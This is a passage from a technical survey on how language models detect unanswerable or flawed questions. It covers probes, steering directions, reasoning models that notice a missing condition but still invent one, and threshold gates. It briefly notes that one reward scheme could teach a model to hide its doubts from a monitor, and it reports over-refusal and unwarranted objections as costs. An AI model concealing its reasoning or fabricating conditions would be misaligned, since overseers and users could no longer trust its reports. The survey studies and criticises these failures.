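Researchers could estimate the two parts separately. Among questions the model tries to answer, the difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable ones estimates $a$, the recognition part. Among unanswerable questions, the difference between those the model declines and those it answers estimates $b$. Adding each estimate to the hidden states on its own would show which one produces abstention. But the unanswerable questions that the model answers may be the ones where the recognition signal is weak. The estimate of $a$ would then be too small, and the estimate of $b$ would include some recognition.

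A second experiment would avoid this problem by varying which reply means that the answer is missing. In half the prompts, the correct reply would be "A" if the passage lacks the answer and "B" if it contains the answer, and in the other half the letters would be swapped. If the direction represents recognition that the answer is missing, adding it should make the model choose whichever letter means "missing" in that prompt. If it merely promotes the word "unanswerable", it should have no consistent effect on the letters. Another useful test would be to add the direction under an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention abstention and check whether the model writes, in its own words, that the answer is missing.

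### Why a good detector may be a poor way to change the reply

A direction that detects a property well may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. Steering a model means shifting its hidden states to change its replies, which requires moving them to where the other class lies. A covariance-adjusted detector is designed to ignore irrelevant variation, so it may point in a different direction. In the invented example, $d$ is (3, 2) and the detector $q$ is proportional to (4, 1). Adding $d$ to the answerable average, (2, 2), gives the unanswerable average, (5, 4). Adding (4, 1) gives (6, 3), which is not the average of either class.

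Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to detection, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers chose strengths at which each one changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

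For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector was never the best direction for steering. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering with the best truthfulness detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. The best sentiment detector steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered better than either.

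This makes failed interventions harder to interpret. When Davide and Collovà removed their probe's direction from Minerva's hidden states, only three replies changed. The later layers may not have used the information about false premises, but removing a probe's direction can also leave much of that information in place. In the invented example, ablating (4, 1) leaves the class averages about 1.2 apart, mostly in the second number, while erasure would have removed that difference.

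Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on answerable factual questions. They calculated the direction by comparing questions on which none of a model's six replies was correct with questions on which at least one was. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate on questions that the model had originally answered. An error is unstable if the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, and stable if it did so in at least four. In both cases, none of the replies was correct.

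| Questions and direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Stable errors, "unknown" direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Unstable errors, "unknown" direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Unstable errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

At this moderate strength, the intervention was far more selective than Lavi and colleagues' strongest push. It mostly replaced answers that already tended to vary. A stronger push in a random direction also affected unstable errors more than stable ones, so the pattern arises partly because unstable answers are easy to change. But when the two directions had the same side effects on neutral text, the "unknown" direction produced at least three times as many new abstentions as the random one.

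The direction again combines ignorance with a decision to abstain. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the examples without a correct answer, and Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will answer correctly. They did not calculate a direction from wrong answers alone, which would have come closer to isolating ignorance. The gap between the best detector and the difference of means was also less clear for this concept, since the detector produced fewer abstentions than the difference of means in Llama but about as many in the other two models.

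### Familiar names and the default refusal

Questions about particular people and things provide better evidence that recognition itself affects the reply. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

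The researchers measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and looked for features with a large difference across all four types of name. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

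Adding the direction of the "unknown" feature to the smaller model's chat version made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, whatever the type of name. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state, so that no layer could write along it, sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

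This design separates recognition from refusal better than the passage experiments do. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features by whether the model could recall facts, not by whether it abstained. They also found these features in the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline questions. That later training seems to have used an existing signal. However, the pushes were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, so they may have had effects that ordinary recognition doesn't.

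The researchers also found a way the signal could affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they give less weight to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the weight these heads gave to a name, even a famous one, and adding the "known" direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to refuse and less likely to retrieve a fact.

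Recognising a name might also affect what a model says by switching off a default refusal. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, which lets the model answer, while an unfamiliar name leaves the refusal in place. This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. For example, the model may recognise a researcher's name and then invent the title of a paper.

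Whether a model recognises a name is therefore a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. Recognising a name also differs from giving reliable information about it, a distinction that *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) examines in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A question about why Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize contains a very familiar name and a false premise. If recognising Einstein suppresses a refusal, it could make the model more likely to accept the wrong year. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test false premises, but researchers could do so by adding the "unknown" direction to the model's hidden states as it processes such questions. This would show whether the model corrects the year or just claims not to know who Einstein is.

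## Why do reasoning models notice a missing condition and still answer?

Reasoning models sometimes say outright that a condition is missing, whereas the earlier experiments could only infer from hidden states that a model had detected the problem. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from SUM, the dataset of edited competition problems, in which a fraction's denominator is missing its last term. Qwen3-8B pointed out the gap almost at once, but then made an assumption about the missing term and answered after 6,148 tokens. Most of the evidence on problems with a missing condition comes from open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

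### How often reasoning models abstain

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions with missing information, false premises and unknown answers. Its makers found that intensive reasoning training can make a model worse at abstaining, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. The closed and open models that Gu and colleagues tested solved most well-specified problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information.

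Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families on AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop as soon as they noticed this, but every model was still worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others. Overall, the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering, although only four of the six pairs drove that result. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, which is plausible, but the two versions of a model can differ in other parts of their training too.

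The models usually noticed the missing condition early. Another language model labelled each sentence of their reasoning, and the first mention of missing information came within roughly the first quarter of it. The models then kept reasoning, for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. In a small comparison study, 83 people took about the same time on both kinds of question.

### Three ways a response can end

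In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in five models. Three are R1-Distill models, which were trained to reason using text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, and two are from the Qwen3 family. They instructed the models to assume nothing beyond the problem and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if the problem lacked information.

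The responses ended in one of three ways. Some correctly abstained. For example, one said that an expression couldn't be calculated because the problem never defined the operation ⊗. Others invented a condition, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and used it to calculate an answer. The rest reached the 10,000-token limit while still reasoning, often after repeatedly returning to the same doubt. The researchers call this last outcome "cognitive fixation". The table shows how often each outcome occurred on SUM's 284 unanswerable test problems.

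| Model | Abstained | Invented a condition | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Every model, then, failed to finish more often than it made something up. But some of the unfinished responses may have needed more tokens. Qian and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, and in their tests R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 28% of the same problems and Qwen3-8B on 60%. Accuracy on SUM's answerable problems was also higher, at 78% instead of 62% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 80% instead of 61% for Qwen3-8B. The two studies differ in other settings as well, so the token limit may not explain the whole difference.

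On UMWP, the dataset of school-level word problems, at most 16.3% of responses failed to finish. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained in 30.7% of its responses and invented a condition in 53.3%. When the arithmetic is easy, a model can apparently supply the missing condition and finish quickly.

### What failing models can say partway through

To find out whether the failing models had noticed the problem, Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning and made them give a final answer immediately. They did this at each "wait" in the unfinished responses and at each paragraph break in the others.

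In more than half of the unfinished responses, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. It could also do so in a sizeable share of the responses that went on to invent a condition, and more often in larger models. Because a model might say "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it at each stopping point to explain why the problem was unanswerable. In both groups, the model gave a correct explanation for a high percentage of problems.

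Asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is, which weakens the second test. A model that had noticed nothing could then search for the missing condition. The first test gives no such hint, but a long response has many stopping points where the model can abstain. Some of those abstentions are also false alarms. When Liu and colleagues intervened every time R1-Distill-Llama-8B said "I don't know" at a stopping point, its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62.0% to 58.1%.

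Even with these reservations, many failing models had evidently detected that something was missing. The clearest evidence comes from cases like the incomplete denominator, where the model's output mentions the missing information without prompting.

### Reading the reasoning with a probe

Liu and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each model. They used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM and sampled 1,000 token positions from the reasoning on each problem. The probe doesn't read the complete hidden state. It reads $x_i$, the vector that one layer's attention heads add to the hidden state at token $i$. The score after $t$ tokens is the average of the probe's predictions so far:

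$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot x_i}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's weights. Averaging stops a single unusual token from deciding the result.

The probe became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most models its accuracy passed 0.8 by the end. Over the complete reasoning, its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP. The probe was not trained on UMWP, so its accuracy there fits the good transfer between mathematics datasets found with other probes.

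Most of the detectable information about a missing condition is already present in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before it writes anything. Kamiński and colleagues probed the model at the last token of the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.871 on SUM and 0.948 on UMWP. Liu and colleagues' probe of the same model, with its whole reasoning available, scored 0.912 and 0.926. Their probe's accuracy may start low and rise because an average over few tokens is noisy, and because opening words such as "Okay, so I have this problem" carry little information.

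Later in the reasoning, the probe may partly be detecting the model's written remarks about missing information. Liu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier given only the written reasoning.

### Is low confidence in abstaining the cause?

Liu and colleagues propose that the models recognise the gap but lack the confidence to act on it. To test this, they measured how confident a model was whenever it replied "I don't know" at a stopping point. If the most probable token at step $i$ of an $n$-token reply has probability $p_i$, the confidence is

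$$C = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a confidence of about 0.88. On average, confidence was lower in responses that later failed than in those that ended in abstention. The responses that failed also produced "I don't know" at fewer of their stopping points.

These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The researchers grouped responses by whether they ended in abstention, and a response that ends that way will naturally include "I don't know" more often and with higher confidence. The measure also captures only the model's confidence in the words "I don't know" once it has generated them, and doesn't compare the probability of abstaining with that of giving a number.

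Confidence in the wording of an abstention can't be all that decides whether a model abstains. At the points where the probe raised an alarm, Qwen3-8B's abstentions had an average confidence of 90.9%, but the model abstained on only 48.3% of problems. After the intervention described next, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 78.1% of problems with a lower confidence of 87.3%.

### Inserting guidance when the probe raises an alarm

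Their remedy works while the model is reasoning:

1. The system divides the reasoning into segments, for instance at the word "wait".
2. At the end of each segment, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable.
3. If the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP), the system inserts an instruction that forbids unstated assumptions. It orders the model to output "I don't know" at once if any step depends on missing information.
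4. The system also ends the reasoning early instead of letting it continue indefinitely.

The table shows abstention on unanswerable problems and accuracy on answerable ones, before and after the intervention.

| Model | SUM: abstention | SUM: answer accuracy | UMWP: abstention | UMWP: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
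| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

With the intervention, abstention on SUM rose by 24 to 53 points, while answer accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. The models gave the right reason for 84% to 88% of their abstentions on SUM, slightly less than the 85% to 92% without the intervention, so they weren't just repeating a phrase. Reasoning on the unanswerable problems also became shorter, falling from 5,088 to 2,419 tokens for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

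The instruction raised abstention more than ending the reasoning early did. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SUM, abstention rose to 43.3% with the instruction alone and to 26.1% with early ending alone. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction also made the model invent conditions more often, with the rate rising from 27.8% to 33.4%.

Liu and colleagues also tried triggering the same intervention from the model's answers at stopping points instead of from the probe. On SUM, the probe led to more abstention in all five models, by 32 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but only 4 for Qwen3-14B. On UMWP, acting on Qwen3-8B's own "I don't know" gave 91.3% abstention, compared with 87.3% for the probe, but lowered answer accuracy to 90.0%. They did not test giving the instruction on every problem regardless of the probe's score, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on detection.

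### Detecting the gap from the written reasoning

A monitor may not need hidden states if the model writes down its doubts. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine". They identified 102 such phrases by comparing a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems with its reasoning on versions with information removed.

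One of their two stopping rules checks the reasoning every 250 tokens and calculates the density of phrases, which is the number so far divided by the length of the reasoning. The researchers need only answerable problems to set the threshold. With 99 of them, they would record the highest density each one reached and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. The rule would then have at most a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a new answerable problem from the same source.

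Across 12 reasoning models and four mathematics datasets, this rule stopped the models on 49% to 75% of the unanswerable problems and 2.6% to 5.5% of the answerable ones. Without it, the models abstained on only 0.5% to 9% of the unanswerable problems. So the written reasoning often contains unusually strong signs of doubt that the final answer doesn't reflect. UMWP had the lowest detection rate because many responses ended before the first check.

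Xie and colleagues also tested Liu and colleagues' probe on two 14-billion-parameter models, setting its threshold on school mathematics problems. The probe wrongly stopped 2.6% to 6.0% of answerable problems in the two datasets of similar problems, but 31% to 41% in the other two, where the phrase rule wrongly stopped 3% to 6%. One of these last two datasets has only 52 problems of each kind, but its results agree with the other's. Longer reasoning also gives the probe more chances to cross its threshold. These errors reflect the common problem that a threshold set on one dataset may not suit another, and they don't show that the probe ranks problems badly.

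Qian and colleagues instead use a second model to read the reasoning. Their monitor, a commercial model called Jev, receives the problem, the reasoning so far and a statement. The statement says that the reasoning has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to reach a definite answer. About every 256 tokens, Jev returns the probability $p$ that this is true, and the system updates a running total:

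$$S \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; S + \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}$$

When $S$ first rises above zero, the system inserts a reminder to check whether the problem includes everything needed, and resets $S$ to zero. If $S$ then reaches a threshold, the system ends the reasoning and writes "I don't know", and the model then supplies the reason. With Qwen3-8B's threshold of 4, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95 after the reminder would bring $S$ to 2.2, 1.8 and 4.7, so the third check would end the reasoning.

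Reminders alone had almost no effect on abstention, which went from 72% to 74% for Qwen3-8B and from 36% to 32% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a subset of the test problems. The gain came from taking the decision away from the model. Liu and colleagues' instruction, which left the final decision to the model but required it to abstain if anything was missing, also worked much better than the mild reminder. A reminder does little if the model has already identified the missing condition and tends to answer anyway.

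Qian and colleagues compared the methods on SUM and UMWP together. False abstentions are those on answerable problems.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: abstention | Qwen3-8B: false abstention | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: abstention | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.5% | 2.4% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| AbstentionBench's prompt | 82.2% | 10.1% | 52.2% | 4.6% |
| Phrase counting | 85.8% | 8.9% | 62.7% | 5.0% |
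| Probe and instruction | 86.5% | 5.0% | 67.6% | 4.5% |
| Second model | 87.2% | 8.0% | 59.4% | 4.8% |

The probe method arguably has the best balance on both models, even though the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. On Qwen3-8B, it abstained about as often as the second-model method, with fewer false abstentions. But the comparison favors the probe, because the probe was trained on problems from SUM. Unlike the probe, the other methods can also work with closed models if the full reasoning is visible.

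### Changing what training rewards

Training in mathematical reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer, and its problems nearly always have one, so models get little training in when to abstain. If this causes the failure, rewarding abstention on problems with missing conditions should reduce it.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The training raised abstention from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the confidence measurements, because the researchers changed the reward and the models' behaviour changed as a result. The training also made the models better at noticing gaps, so not all of the gain came from acting on what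 they noticed.

After training, the first model's reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases and the second's in 64.7%, so they missed it in 22% and 35%. If the models abstained only when they had identified the gap, they noticed it but still answered in about 14% and 12% of cases, which makes failing to notice the bigger problem at that stage.

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, aims to close the remaining gap between noticing a missing condition and abstaining. The model must judge whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it judges the problem unanswerable. Training rewards a judgement that matches the final response and penalises abstaining on well-specified problems. The trained models abstained in nearly all cases where they had detected missing information. But that measure excludes cases where the model doesn't detect the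 missing information, and an early judgement could miss an omission that only becomes apparent during an attempted solution.

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward models for stopping soon after they notice the gap. If a response's reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10 and properly abstains. It earns 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it writes 12. If it writes 40 sentences and then invents an answer, it earns 0.125. When no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero, so a model that invents an answer without admitting the gap earns 0.5. The reward could therefore teach a model to hide its doubts. The researchers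 checked for a different loophole, delaying the first mention, and found that the models mostly became shorter without mentioning the gap later.

On average across four models, this training improved abstention by 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%, but reduced answer accuracy by about 3 points. Its main advantage is efficiency. On AbstentionBench, three smaller models abstained more often when rewarded only for correctness than when trained with this reward, but they answered fewer answerable questions correctly.

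Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared their method with Liu and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using 1,000 held-out questions. Abstention accuracy was 0.794 for the original model, 0.792 for the probe method, and 0.834 for the trained model. The probe method wrongly abstained at a rate of 0.333, compared with 0.184 for the trained model.

The probe probably had less room to help here, because the prompt already told the model to stop when it noticed a gap. The questions also went well beyond mathematics, so one probe had to detect several reasons a question can be unanswerable. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't give the original model's rate of wrongful abstention, so it's unclear how much of the 0.333 the intervention caused.

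## Can the signal be used to make a model abstain or ask?

A gate is software around a model that acts when a detector's score passes a threshold. It can decline to answer, tell the model to check the premise, or have the model ask the user for more information. Liu and colleagues' intervention does this in the middle of a model's reasoning. Other gates act before the model writes anything. Unlike steering, they don't change the hidden states.

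### From a score to an action

The gate that Kamiński and colleagues built has four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, and a probe calculates a score $s$ from the hidden state at the last token.
2. A calibration formula converts the score into a probability that the question is unanswerable.
3. The software compares this probability with a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main tests.
4. Below the threshold, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the software outputs a fixed refusal or, in a conversation, tells the model to ask about the most important missing detail.

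The second step is necessary because a probe's own probabilities can be too extreme on new questions. Platt scaling corrects them with two numbers, $A$ and $B$, fitted to labelled examples that the probe was not trained on:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

Without calibration, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, so a score of 3 gives a probability of 95%. If fitting produces $A$ = 0.5 and $B$ = −0.2, the same score gives 79%. Calibration keeps the questions in the same order but may change which ones pass the threshold.

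The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. In one variant of their gate, Kamiński and colleagues set the cost of an extra exchange at 0.1, plus 0.7 if the user had already given enough information, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. Suppose that information is missing with probability $p$, and that the model's accuracy is $a$ when nothing is missing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p + (1-p)(1-a)$, and asking has an expected cost of $0.1 + 0.7(1-p)$. The two are equal when $p$ is

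$$\tau^* = \frac{a - 0.2}{a + 0.7}$$

The threshold is 0.4 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 50% accuracy, because a model that is often wrong loses less by asking. This calculation assumes that asking for a missing detail always leads to a correct answer, which is far from true.

A gate is more complex than stating the threshold in the prompt, but it applies the threshold in software instead of relying on the model to do so. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests prompting with a scoring rule that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* points for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters barely responded to the threshold, even when the researchers told them how likely their answer was to be correct. When the prompt did not explicitly offer "I abstain"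 as a reply, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

### Challenging a premise only when the probe raises an alarm

Wagner used a gate to decide when to tell a model to look for a false premise. Llama-3.1-8B had objected to many sound questions, as well as ones with false premises, when it was given this instruction on every CREPE question. He tested the gate on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions that the probe had not seen in training, and he fixed his hypotheses beforehand. The gate gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most likely to have a false premise. A random gate gave it for the same share of questions, chosen without the probe. The table shows how often each model contested the premise.

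| When the model received the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premises | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| At random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe raised an alarm | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

For Llama, the probe gate kept more than half of the warranted objections and removed three quarters of the unwarranted ones. The random gate reduced both by about two thirds, so giving the instruction less often can't explain the improvement. When Qwen always received the instruction, it objected to sound and false premises about equally often, so its selectivity came from the probe.

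Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the gain is smaller if precision has its usual meaning, the share of challenges that are warranted. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, that share was 56% for Llama without the gate (74 of every 131) and 75% with it (42 of every 56).

A warranted objection can still give the wrong correction. Wagner checked the replies against the corrections in CREPE, using a model that judges whether one text follows from another. When the models always received the instruction, 47% of Llama's replies to false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's passed the check. Among Llama's explicit objections, 53% passed. Some of the rest were confident but wrong, while others may have been correct but worded in a way the checker missed. If Llama's objections with the gate were right equally often, the gate would have led to a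 correct explanation for about 22% of the false premises.

Unwarranted objections also matter more in ordinary use than in a balanced test, because most questions have sound premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 questions from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found false premises in about 13%. They then tested existing premise-checking methods on four datasets and scored the replies from 1 to 5. A false-premise question earned 5 if the reply clearly explained the error, and a sound question earned 5 if the reply simply answered it. If the average scores for the two kinds are $V_F$ and $V_T$, the expected score in ordinary use is

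$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

One example is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions about cancer without reference passages. When it answered directly, it averaged 1.09 on questions with false premises and 5.00 on questions with sound ones, for an expected score of 4.49. When it first had to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, it averaged 4.19 on false premises and 1.07 on sound ones, for an expected score of 1.48. On these figures, checking first would score higher only if more than 56% of questions had false premises.

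Direct answering had the best expected score overall, mainly because the models were poor at checking facts. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash individual premises about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It did better on simple Wikidata facts with web search, rejecting 94% of the false premises and accepting 76% of the true ones.

The expected score gives equal weight to a lost point on either kind of question, although supporting a false belief about cancer could do more harm than raising an unnecessary objection. False premises may also be more common in medical questions than in general conversation. Even so, the results show why premise checkers should not be judged only on questions with false premises.

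A gate could reduce the damage by sending fewer sound questions to a weak checker. Wang and colleagues did not test one, but Wagner's results for Llama allow a rough estimate. Suppose 130 out of 1,000 questions have false premises and the rates from CREPE still apply. Always giving the instruction would produce about 96 warranted objections and 496 unwarranted ones. The probe gate would produce about 55 warranted and 122 unwarranted, a large improvement, but more than two thirds of its objections would still be unwarranted.

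### Separate limits for two kinds of error

A gate can also combine the answerability score with answer confidence. On SelfAware, answer confidence mostly separated right answers from wrong ones, while the answerability score separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Wagner's two-threshold policy therefore outputs an answer only if both scores are high enough.

He allowed the policy to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. Within these limits, the policy should maximize its coverage, which is the share of correct answers it lets through.

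A policy could stay within the limits on a small sample by luck. Wagner therefore chose the thresholds on one part of the data and used a second part to calculate an upper bound on each error rate. The bound is the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as he saw. For Llama-3.1-8B, the policy answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the second part. If the true rate were $u$, the chance of this would be $(1-u)^{41}$, so the bound is given by

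$$(1-u)^{41} = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/41} \approx 0.07$$

This is well within the limit of 15%. The policy also let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, a rate of 17%. Because the sample is so small, the upper bound on that rate is 38%, which is still within the limit of 50%. Both limits therefore hold with at least 90% confidence.

The table compares the coverage of four policies on a third part of the data. A tick marks a policy that Wagner calls certified, meaning both bounds were within their limits.

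| Model | Confidence threshold | Answerability threshold | Learned combination | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 ✓ | 0.50 | 0.88 ✓ | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 ✓ | 0.55 ✓ | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 ✓ | 0.44 ✓ | 0.81 ✓ | 0.75 ✓ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.41 | 0.35 ✓ | 0.47 | 0.47 ✓ |

For Llama, two thresholds let through 75% of the correct answers, while a confidence threshold let through only 31%. A confidence threshold has to be very strict to block enough unanswerable questions, so it also blocks many correct answers.

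The learned combination, a logistic regression on the two scores, did slightly better for Llama, with a coverage of 0.81. Wagner argues that this combination can't provide a separate guarantee for each kind of error, yet he calculated both bounds for it too. A more convincing advantage of two thresholds is that they show why the policy declined a question, which is useful if the system should respond differently to an unanswerable question than to one the model probably got wrong.

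The samples are too small for close comparisons. Llama gave only 16 correct answers in the test data. The two-threshold policy let through 12 of them, the learned combination 13 and the confidence threshold 5. No policy met both limits for Qwen2.5-3B, because each one answered 1 of 28 unanswerable questions, which put the bound at 16%, above the 15% limit. Wagner describes the two-threshold policy as the only certified one for Qwen2.5-14B, but his results show that the answerability threshold also met both limits, with lower coverage.

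Wagner also repeated the procedure for four of the models on 100 random splits of the data. The two-threshold policy met both limits in 68 splits for Llama and 18 to 32 for the others. Llama's average coverage was 0.59, so the reported 0.75 came from a favourable split. On the test data, certified policies never exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions and rarely exceeded the limit on wrong answers. The bounds therefore seem reliable, but a policy often fails to meet them with so little data.

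The certified limits apply only to new questions from the same source. SelfAware is an easy case, because its answerable and unanswerable questions differ so much in wording. On CREPE, Wagner used a single threshold on the probe's score and certified that four of the five models would answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. But the models then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test data.

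### Single questions from an unfamiliar source

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether a gate would work on a kind of question its probe was not trained on. They used 2,368 questions from four of their datasets, half of them unanswerable. A reply counted as correct if it refused an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. The table shows the share of correct replies.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
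|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line prompt to abstain | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate did 0.15 to 0.21 better than the ordinary replies but 0.05 to 0.09 worse than the one-line prompt. Prompting is a natural alternative to a gate, since prompt hints had already worked well on passages in 2023 and need no access to hidden states.

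The gate improves on ordinary replies, but it scored only 0.02 to 0.11 higher than refusing every question would. Refusing every question would score 0.50, which is higher than any of these models scored without a gate. With Qwen3.5-9B, the gate refused 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones.

The main problem was again that a threshold set on some kinds of question did not suit another kind. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for Qwen reduced wrongful refusals to 48%, but the score rose only to 0.603, below the prompt's 0.636. A perfect detector that refused the same number of questions would have beaten the prompt, so better detection would help here. Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their gates as a safeguard.

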